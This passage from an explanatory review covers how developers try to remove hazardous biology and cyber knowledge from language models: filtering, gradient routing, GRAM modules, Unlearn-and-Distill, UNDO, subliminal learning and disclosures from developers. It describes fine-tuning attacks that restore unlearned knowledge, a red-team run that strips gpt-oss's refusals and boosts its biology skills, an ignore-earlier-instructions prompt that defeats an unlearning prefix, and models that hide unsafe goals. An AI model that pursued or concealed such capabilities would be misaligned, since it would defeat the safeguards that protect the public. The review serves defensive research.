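*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes the knowledge as "never truly gone". The probe results don't quite support that. The researchers ran the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a model of ordinary language not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 52.8% better on mutations and 77% better on influenza, which puts Llama's correlations at about 0.10 and 0.26. Much of the signal therefore came from something other than Evo 2's training on genomes, perhaps the labelled examples used to train the probes. Evo 2's advantage over Llama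 does suggest that it learned something relevant from the organisms it did train on.

### Why filtering held in one case and failed in the other

The most likely reason is that the two kinds of material differ in how well one part can be predicted from another. Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a model that trains on several of them has learned most of what it needs to predict another. The answers to many WMDP questions are separate facts that a model cannot work out from related facts. The Evo 2 results support this, since recovery was quick between species and slow or absent between genera, where the sequences are less alike. Filtering seems to protect material roughly to the extent that a model cannot infer it from the remaining data combined with whatever an attacker can add.

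The attacked models also had only a weak ability to recover. A rank correlation of 0.164 matches that of an unfiltered model, which is also poor at this task. Wei, Siegel and Henderson say that Evo 2's abilities remain too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized. The influenza data also cover only one type of virus.

The studies also had different controls. O'Brien and colleagues trained a matching unfiltered model for each filtered one, so they could attribute differences to the filter. The BioRiskEval comparison had no unfiltered Evo 2, and ESM 2 is a different kind of model that works on proteins, so it is hard to say how much of Evo 2's low starting score came from the filter.

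Neither study settles what would happen in a large language model. Its training text would be similar to that of O'Brien and colleagues' models, but it may be much better than those models at inferring missing facts from related ones, which would make it more like Evo 2.

### Confining the knowledge during pretraining

Filtering only works on documents that the developer identifies. If a filter misses a tenth of the dangerous text, the model learns from that tenth. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tolerate such errors. The developer lets the model learn the material but steers that knowledge into a chosen part of the network, then deletes that part after training.

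Normally, each text can change every weight. Gradient routing leaves the model's predictions as they are but alters the signal that tells the weights how to change. At a chosen set of activations a, the training program multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the text:

routed gradient = m · ∂L/∂a

The model learns as usual where m is 1, but learns nothing from the text through activations where m is 0. The researchers add extra neurons to some layers, route learning from the forget set towards them during pretraining, and delete them afterwards. A few steps of fine-tuning on other text then repair the damage the deletion does to the model's general performance.

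They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and the attack fine-tuned each model on 64 of them. When the researchers had labelled every story in the forget set, a model trained without those stories resisted the attack best. RMU looked strongest before the attack, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. Gradient routing was about as robust as RMU after an adjustment for the general damage it did to the model, and the two together were more robust than either alone.

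When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the others as ordinary text, the order changed, and gradient routing beat data filtering both before and after the attack. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which the labelled stories create useful features in the extra neurons. When the model trains on an unlabelled forest story, those features already help predict it, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about forests. Gradient routing also reduces the model's general ability, and the loss grows with the amount of text routed.

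In a larger test, the team trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neuron positions in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the model broadly, raising its prediction error by 1.69 on the WMDP biology forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then attacked it by training it for 20 steps on two documents from the forget set.

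The error on hazardous text was then still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. This means the model assigned the correct next token about 17% less probability on average in hazardous text and 3% less in web text. The gap was almost as large when the researchers ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the method had removed more than those words. But an attack with two documents is very light, and a rise in prediction error does not measure how many WMDP questions the model could still answer.

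*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a refinement called selective gradient masking, which masks the gradients of the weights instead of those of the activations and can do so in every layer. This disturbs general ability less and lets less of the unwanted material leak into the other weights. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, comparing the method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping the rest than either filter did. Measurements of the gradients also supported the idea of absorption, since unlabelled biology texts mostly changed the weights set aside for biology.

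Both methods appeal to developers because one pretraining run produces both a complete model and a reduced one, whereas filtering would take two. Developers must still plan the removal before pretraining begins. Cloud and colleagues add that gradient routing is sensitive to the choice of text, neurons and mask values, which makes it hard to balance forgetting against general ability.

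## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Instead of using data filtering or gradient routing, a developer who already has a finished model can unlearn the dangerous material in it and then train a second model to imitate the result. The second step is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the predictions of a teacher model. AI companies already distill large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed using the same step to make unlearning withstand relearning attacks.

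At each position in a text, distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token v:

L = Σ P_teacher(v | x) · log [P_teacher(v | x) / P_student(v | x)]

Distillation trains a student model to minimize the KL divergence between the teacher's token probabilities and its own, a measure that some retain losses also use. Pretraining pushes a model towards the token that actually comes next, but distillation pushes it towards the teacher's probabilities, whichever token comes next in the text. If a teacher produces noise on a virology paper, a student distilled on that paper learns to produce the same noise and little virology.

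### Imitating a model that never learned

Many unlearning methods aim to make a model's outputs match those of an oracle model. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a method does this almost perfectly. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model, the reference model, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean stood in for the dangerous knowledge. They pretrained an oracle model of the same design on the English tokens alone.

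They then trained the reference model to copy the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero. They did the same with a student that started from random weights. All three models behaved almost identically, and none could predict Korean.

The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on Korean text for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated the attack with ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each stage. The student that had started as the reference model regained Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, where a model with 300 million parameters had learned all four arithmetic operations and its oracle knew only addition and subtraction.

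The two students had the same design and the same teacher and differed only in their starting weights, so the fast recovery must have come from something the reference model's weights still held. Tests of outputs alone therefore cannot establish that knowledge is gone, even when they compare a model with a true oracle. This limits the test that Zhang and colleagues used on TOFU and the definition of unlearning behind ECO, since both are based on whether a model behaves like an oracle. The match in the Korean experiment was close but not exact, so small differences in the outputs might still have carried a trace of Korean. But the random student's match was not exact either, and that student did not recover.

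### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who had an oracle model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. In their procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer first applies a standard unlearning method to the finished model, then distills the result into a randomly initialized model of the same design. The distillation uses the original pretraining text without labels, so half of the text in the language experiment was Korean.

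The team made teachers with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU, trying eight learning rates for each. On the language task, the original model's prediction error was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean. MaxEnt raised the Korean error to 12.38 and the English error only to 4.99. Assigning equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give an error of 12.45, so MaxEnt came close to its target of uniform guessing. Gradient difference raised the Korean error to 35.1 and the English error to 5.08. RMU did worse. Even its mildest setting raised the English error to 5.46 and the Korean error only to 7.27.

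All six students, one for each method on each task, relearned the forgotten material more slowly than their teachers did. Some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This held for both the worst case over all the learning rates and the average.

The student distilled from the RMU teacher on arithmetic resisted relearning better than its teacher did, but less well than any other student. That teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction, the skills it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to lose. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. The original model scored about 87% on both pairs of skills.

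If unlearning leaves traces of the hazardous knowledge in the teacher, the student can pick them up by copying the teacher's predictions. These traces need not show in the teacher's answers. Suppose an unlearned teacher completes "7 × 8 =" with a wrong number, but gives 56 a probability of 5% and most other numbers 0.1%. The teacher would rarely answer correctly, but a student trained on the full list of probabilities would still learn that 56 is more likely than most other numbers. A short relearning attack could then make 56 the student's most likely answer. Lee and colleagues concede that their method depends on the quality of the first unlearning step.

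### Leaks through ordinary text

The teacher can also pass on dangerous knowledge through harmless texts. The team's June 2025 post about the work, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer deletes every sentence that gives the secret location but keeps a sentence that gives only the other location. When the teacher predicts the location in that sentence, it assigns a high probability to both places, and the student learns both.

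The team saw a similar effect in a preliminary experiment. They distilled a teacher that had not been unlearned and left the forget texts out of the distillation data, but the student still did well on the material to be forgotten. That experiment used simple children's stories, where the texts to forget closely resemble the texts to keep. When they tried the same thing with Korean and English, leaving out the Korean text did keep the student from learning Korean.

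Two other studies found similar leaks. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorise random pairings of token sequences and classes. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences then classified unseen sequences with better-than-chance accuracy. Because the pairings were random, the information must have come through the probabilities. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), students picked up knowledge of subjects missing from their distillation data, though it was often fragile. Neither study used unlearned teachers, so the results show how much can leak from a teacher that still uses what it knows.

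Unlearning the teacher before distillation should close most of this channel, but it did not in one of the team's tests. They made a small model forget how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning attacks that a model trained on filtered data would have withstood.

For dangerous knowledge, this failure may be a better guide than the successes. An unlearning method can cleanly separate Korean from English because they share few words, and multiplication from addition because they are easy to tell apart. Trees are harder to separate out because they appear in stories about many subjects. Hazardous virology is similarly mixed in with ordinary biology, and RMU's heavy losses on elementary virology questions show how hard it is to separate the two.

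### Is it just a filter?

Fabien, an unlearning researcher, questioned in a comment on the team's post whether the method differs from data filtering at all. He argued that an RMU model produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves like the original, so distilling it would amount to using it as a classifier and training a new model on the text it treats as harmless. If so, a developer could get the same result by training a small classifier on a little labelled data and pretraining on the filtered text.

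One of the team's two replies was the data centre example, which shows that a teacher's predictions on harmless text matter too. Fabien doubted that this helps with RMU, because he expected an RMU model to predict harmless text almost exactly as the original does, including the leaks. He was about 60% confident, and neither side had run the experiment.

The other reply was that filtering needs many more labels. Unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language experiment, while filtering requires a decision about every document. But a classifier can make those decisions, and O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that does so with little extra compute. Their results weaken the claim that labelling makes filtering impractical, at least for scientific knowledge that has its own vocabulary.

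Distillation still has one practical advantage over filtering the pretraining data. A developer can adjust the unlearning until the teacher behaves as intended before starting the long training run, whereas the effects of filtering appear only after pretraining. Fabien replied that behaviour is a poor guide here too, because unlearning is shallow. A teacher may refuse to help with a weapon and still predict the relevant pretraining text well enough to pass the knowledge on.

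### UNDO

Unlearn-and-Distill costs about as much as pretraining the model again. To lower the cost, Lee and colleagues looked for a starting point between the old weights and entirely new ones. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs or UNDO, adds a step in the middle. The developer unlearns as before, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and then repairs the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged one into it. The damage follows a formula:

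θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed denotes the weights after unlearning, and N denotes random noise of the kind developers use as starting weights. The mixing coefficient α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise.

If a weight is 0.8, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and the random draw N is 0.5, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. With α = 0.2 it would be 0.65, much closer to the old value. With α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old weight remains, and the method becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

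Most of the change in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and the noise adds little. In the experiments, too, changing β usually made little difference, while raising α consistently made the models harder to retrain.

The distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass over the pretraining data. A larger α does more damage, so the repair takes longer, but less of the old structure is left for an attacker to revive. To measure this trade, the researchers compared each model's performance P on the forgotten task after an attack:

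robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

The score is 0 if UNDO does no better than unlearning alone and 1 if it does as well as filtering the data. If an attack brought an unlearned model back to 80% on multiplication, a filtered model to 50% and an UNDO model to 65%, the UNDO model's robustness would be (65 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.5. The 50% is realistic, since the attack in the team's arithmetic experiment brought even the filtered model to that level.

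On the language task, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and α = 0.2 already helped. On arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before the models resisted relearning much better. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO at its strongest matches the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the compute and requiring labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

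They also compared UNDO with SAM, with RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations on forget texts, and with UNDIAL, which uses distillation without first damaging the weights. SAM and RepNoise resisted the attack at first but lost much of their protection as it continued to 500 steps. UNDO with α = 0.6 had the best balance between remembering and forgetting at every attack strength, in both language and arithmetic.

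### WMDP results

The team then tried UNDO on a model they had not pretrained, Google's Gemma-2-2B. They found the WMDP forget and retain texts hard to use, especially in biology, because the two sets differ in many ways besides how dangerous they are, and an unlearning method can lower its loss by using those other differences to tell them apart. They had a Gemini model rewrite the texts as questions and answers, and used these for unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU. For the UNDO step, they set α to 0.25 and β to 0.

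With these settings, the first step adds no noise and only multiplies every weight by 0.75. This alone destroys no information, because multiplying the weights by 4/3 would restore them. Any real loss of knowledge has to happen during the distillation that follows.

The attackers used seven combinations of training data, text length and small changes to the weights, each at several learning rates. UNDO slowed relearning on both biology and cybersecurity, whichever method had produced the teacher. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. When the researchers plotted general ability against what an attack recovered, UNDO was among the best methods on biology and competitive on cybersecurity, though other methods reached a similar balance.

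Larger values of α might have made the model more resistant to relearning, but the team could not repair the damage those values caused. The table gives Gemma's MMLU accuracy after distillation.

| α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked so well in the smaller experiments, Gemma did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of compute and data. Google had pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens, and they distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% of that. They did not have the original training text, so they used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and chat data. They expect a company with its own pretraining data to avoid the problem.

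That may be right, but the WMDP experiment does not test it. The experiment shows that a light version of UNDO gives light protection and lowers general ability by several times the one point that Zephyr lost with RMU.

### What it would cost on a large model

In the smaller experiments, repairing a model after α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. If the same shares held for Gemma-2-2B, the repair would take between 400 and 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times what the team used. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a larger model on 550 billion tokens.

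The figure of 60 to 80% probably also understates the compute needed, because the team measures compute in training steps, and in distillation the teacher has to process every text as well. As a rule of thumb, running a model on a text takes a third as much compute as training it on that text, so a distillation step takes about a third more compute than an ordinary one when both models are the same size. By that estimate, 60 to 80% of the steps comes to between 80% and 107% of the compute, and UNDO at full strength would save little or nothing over retraining on filtered data.

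Fabien also complained that even a robustness of 50% took about 30% of the pretraining compute, which he called "brutally expensive". He had hoped that 1% might give nearly perfect robustness. The team answered that no such trade-off between compute and robustness had existed before, and that the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between noise levels.

Distillation might need less compute than this experiment suggests. Another commenter had expected a full distillation to take about a tenth of the compute of pretraining, and both the commenter and the team were surprised that it took about as much. The team suggested that they might have needed a different temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's probabilities, or that they had pretrained their models too briefly. The original model's error of 4.94 on English fits the second explanation. It means that the model gave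 the right next token a probability of about 0.7% on average, which is very poor. Replacing a model that has learned so little takes little pretraining, so the comparison makes distillation look compute-intensive. It also makes it hard to tell how either method would behave on a model trained on years of virology papers.

If a company already plans to distill a model, adding an unlearning step to the teacher costs little extra and produces a more robust student. However, this protects only the student. If the student is a smaller version of a large model, the large model still has the knowledge. To remove it from the large model, the company would have to distill into a network of the same size and pay nearly the full cost.

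### Hidden traits that pass to the student

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which bears on whether hidden knowledge survives distillation. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained no reference to owls. This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but failed when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Their explanation is that a gradient step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both models started from the same weights.

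Bruce Lee, the first author of the UNDO paper, sees this as a complementary account of his team's results. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal post from later in 2025, he argues that hidden structure passes from teacher to student only when they share starting weights. A student with fresh weights should therefore learn the teacher's behavior without its hidden structure. He suggests that distilling into fresh weights might also help with a model that behaves well while hiding unsafe goals, because the student would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be, not what it actually is". This is an argument from analogy, and he calls his account of the mechanism speculative.

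Later work supports part of the argument. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ability can pass this way as well as a preference. They taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no pretraining text could contain. This teacher needed 50,000 examples to explain 92% of the variation in the outputs. The researchers then had it continue lists of words and answer ordinary instructions, and deleted everything with digits or words related to the task. A copy of the original Qwen model, trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text, explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. A copy trained on the teacher's words without the probabilities explained none of it.

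An existing skill transferred more easily. Training the teacher to count letters raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student trained on its teacher's answers to unrelated questions, this time without the teacher's probabilities, reached 59.8%. A student built from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

Other results are less favourable to Lee's argument. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with many small open models that differ in known ways. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every control student, and measured how much it typically rose in those cases.

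| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

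Different starting weights thus weaken the transfer a great deal but do not stop it. In a few runs the effect was still large, with a rise of up to 61 points between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. The students were also already trained, unlike the untrained ones in Unlearn-and-Distill, and the trait they picked up was a preference for an animal, which is far simpler than a field of science.

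Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it occurs only in low-rank training such as LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. But Tang and colleagues found it in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all the weights. The disagreement matters for Unlearn-and-Distill because that method also trains all the weights.

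The teachers in these experiments had not unlearned anything and would have shown their hidden trait if asked, whereas an unlearned teacher suppresses its knowledge even when asked. The evidence on subliminal learning therefore doesn't show whether suppressed knowledge could pass to a student through unrelated text. The student that remained vulnerable to relearning stories about trees is more direct evidence.

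### Distilling back into the old weights

Other methods use distillation without starting from a new model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) steers a model away from the forget set by running two smaller models beside it and using them to adjust its predictions. Running three models at once takes a lot of compute, so the paper also fine-tunes the original model to copy the combined system on the forget set. This is close to the oracle-matching experiment, with the combined system in place of the oracle. The Korean result suggests that such a model would relearn quickly, however well it copied the combined system.

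*DUET* (2026) distills a teacher model whose prompt includes a prefix that makes it act as if it had forgotten the target knowledge. A prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions largely defeated the prefix, but not the distilled model, which the researchers tested on 500 questions about Harry Potter. That is an improvement over a hidden instruction, though this test used a prompt and not fine-tuning.

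In his later post, Lee draws the broader conclusion that a network does not store abilities as separate parts, so he thinks removing one means rebuilding much of the structure that supports the others. If so, a robust unlearning method that needs little compute may be impossible. He adds that robust unlearning requires heavy damage to the weights, but that this damage is not sufficient, because it may miss the knowledge or the repair may bring it back.

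The oracle-matching experiment supports the part of this claim about training on outputs. It is weaker evidence about methods that choose which weight changes to make. CIR, for example, does not retrain a model from scratch, yet it limited relearning in small tests by Xiao and colleagues when they paired it with MLP Breaking. One would not expect that result from Lee's view. Nobody has yet tested the two approaches against the same attack on the same model.

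## What developers do about dangerous knowledge in released models

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for closed models, where the company can decide who gets which version.

### A reduced model for the public, the complete one for approved users

Li and colleagues build on an older idea called structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model through a service and keeps control of the weights. In their version, the developer applies unlearning and lets ordinary users query and fine-tune the resulting model. Approved users, such as virologists, security professionals and people who test models for weaknesses, get access to the original model under strict conditions, after the developer verifies who they are and what they intend to do.

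Tiered access is a response to the dual-use objection that attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge. Someone who repairs a flaw in a program, for example, has to understand how an attacker would exploit it. RMU adds to the loss by also damaging a model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Tiered access gives the knowledge back, but only to defenders whom a company has approved.

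Developers disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In July 2026 dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked the American government in a joint letter to leave open-weight models unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he opposes a ban but doubts the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. He wants developers to test models before release to settle such questions. If he is right about biology, the dual-use objection is weaker there than in cybersecurity, where ordinary system administrators need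 much of the knowledge.

Tiered access cannot help with open-weight models, because the developer cannot control who downloads them. With a closed model, the company still holds the complete version, which someone could steal.

### What companies report about closed models

Companies have adopted part of this proposal. Li and colleagues noted that OpenAI had already given selected testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) list the defences now in use as refusal training, classifiers that detect and reject dangerous requests, and vetting that decides which customers may use which models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also says companies limit access with classifiers and refusal training. Approved users therefore get different safeguards or models from the public,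 but none of these measures removes the knowledge from a model.

Roland and colleagues see drawbacks in refusals, classifiers and vetting. Users can jailbreak refusals and classifiers, and the company has to retune both for every release. Vetting applies to a whole account and a whole model, so a customer gets either all of the model's abilities or a weaker model for everything. But a company can change a classifier without retraining the model, which it can't do with unlearning. This may be one reason classifiers have become the usual choice.

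Anthropic has tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, explain that they chose filtering because unlearning struggles to remove harmful material without damaging other abilities, and they cite Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger as evidence. They scored every document in a pretraining set with a classifier, dropped those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models with and without the dropped documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, that is

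(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

so the filter removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores on MMLU, prose and code did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above guessing to begin with, so the result says little about a model that knows the subject well.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on synthetic documents, the classifier that best recognised harmful text was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to look for. But using Sonnet as a second check on real pretraining data slightly raised the WMDP score. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for the test results to carry over. They present the work as an experiment, make no claim about released models, and leave for future work how much knowledge fine-tuning would bring back.

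#### Removable modules

With data filtering, a company that wants to offer both a complete model and one without hazardous knowledge would have to pretrain them separately. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) to get the benefits of filtering from a single pretraining run.

GRAM extends the gradient routing method of Cloud and colleagues by adding a separate module of extra neurons to every layer for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but the training program updates the module more often than the general weights and sometimes freezes the general weights. After training, the developer can delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for an approved laboratory. Each module can be kept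 or deleted separately, so one training run with four modules yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. To compare methods, they looked up how early in its own training an ordinary model had reached the same prediction error:

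compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach that error / steps in its whole training run

A ratio of 1 means a model predicts a subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Deleting a module lowered the ratio for its subject nearly as much as never training on the subject. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the removed material. The filtered models and GRAM resisted relearning it, but a model unlearned with MaxEnt returned almost to the ordinary model's level.

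This is one of the few direct comparisons of unlearning and filtering under the same attack, and unlearning did clearly worse. The test measured how well the models predict text, though, not whether they could help anyone with a task. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. GRAM has not been applied to any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says "we're not sure it ever will be".

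GRAM could in principle also make open-weight releases safer. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which developed GRAM, reports that Amodei's post on open weights pointed to the method as promising for this purpose. A model's developer would have to delete the modules before publishing the weights, since anyone who received the weights could use any modules left in them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

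OpenAI has given the most detailed account of an open-weight release. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, two models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but acknowledged that attackers could undo this by fine-tuning.

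In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked the larger model themselves to find out how dangerous it could become. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to pretrain a comparable model. In a round of reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact.

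Next they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. They let it use a web browser and gave it a mixture of biology datasets, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Because it had trained on WMDP questions, its WMDP score would have meant little, so they measured its ability with other tests.

One test asked long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored a point higher. On four tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five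 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

Similar training in cybersecurity made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional hacking challenges, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time and abandoning good approaches too early.

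OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating known biological threats. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent.

OpenAI also justified the release by pointing out that other open models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated the added risk from gpt-oss. But they warn against judging releases by added risk alone, because even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the increases can add up to a very dangerous model.

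#### What the filter achieved

OpenAI's filtering had no clear effect. The company cut several sets of biology texts by about half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. Wallace and colleagues removed both models' refusals in the same way and compared them. The gpt-oss model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, its WMDP biology score practically matched Llama 4 Maverick's, which also suggests that gpt-oss kept most of the knowledge the benchmark tests.

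O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document their filter flagged and got a much larger effect. Halving a collection is a far weaker measure, since a large model may learn a fact from the half that remains. The comparison with o4-mini is also loose, because the two models may differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues offer the hopeful interpretation that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but they did not test it. They say an attacker might get further than they did by, for example, adding back the filtered documents.

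### What other developers disclose

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports of ten open-weight language models, choosing the most downloaded 2025 release from each of the ten leading organisations, as of October 2025. Six reports mention choosing training data for safety, and the other four, on DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5, do not. IBM's report on Granite 3.3 has a section on this, those on gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 have a paragraph each, and those on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 have a few sentences at most. Some of these passages are about data for later fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

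None of the ten reports mentions training a model to resist tampering, a category that Casper and colleagues say includes unlearning. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against deliberate fine-tuning. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents described above don't report unlearning in any released model either.

Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a method without writing about it, so not mentioning a method is only weak evidence that the developer doesn't use it. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, made the same point to Fortune (2025) about filtering at large companies: "who knows if they do it". She attributes their secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims. The survey also stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the open-weight models of 2026. One of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, came close to the leading American models, according to Axios.

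### Where researchers place unlearning

Casper and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the WMDP paper, don't formally rank safeguards, but they judge filtering training data much more favourably than unlearning. They count filtering among the methods that have worked, at least for whole scientific fields, but warn that the result depends on how a developer does it, and cite gpt-oss as a failure. They write that attackers have consistently undone unlearning and related fine-tuning methods within dozens of training steps. Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of examples. When other teams ran the attacks, the best defences held for several hundred steps, usually with a large loss of the model's general knowledge.

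They still want research on unlearning to continue. They suggest running it for much longer, doing it during pretraining, or studying models that never learned a subject in order to set a better training target. But they acknowledge that methods applied after pretraining may face a fundamental limit. They would also add other safeguards, such as releasing a model in stages so that the developer can watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Li and colleagues had likewise called unlearning one part of a larger solution, alongside screening orders for synthetic DNA.

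Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make the attack burdensome. They estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours. Casper and colleagues also find it unclear how much the need for suitable training texts would hinder an attacker.

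The cost of an attack also falls over time, as processors improve and training becomes more efficient. Suppose a developer wants to keep an attacker with a budget B out for t years, and the cost of a given attack falls by a factor r each year. The attack must then cost at least

C = B · rᵗ

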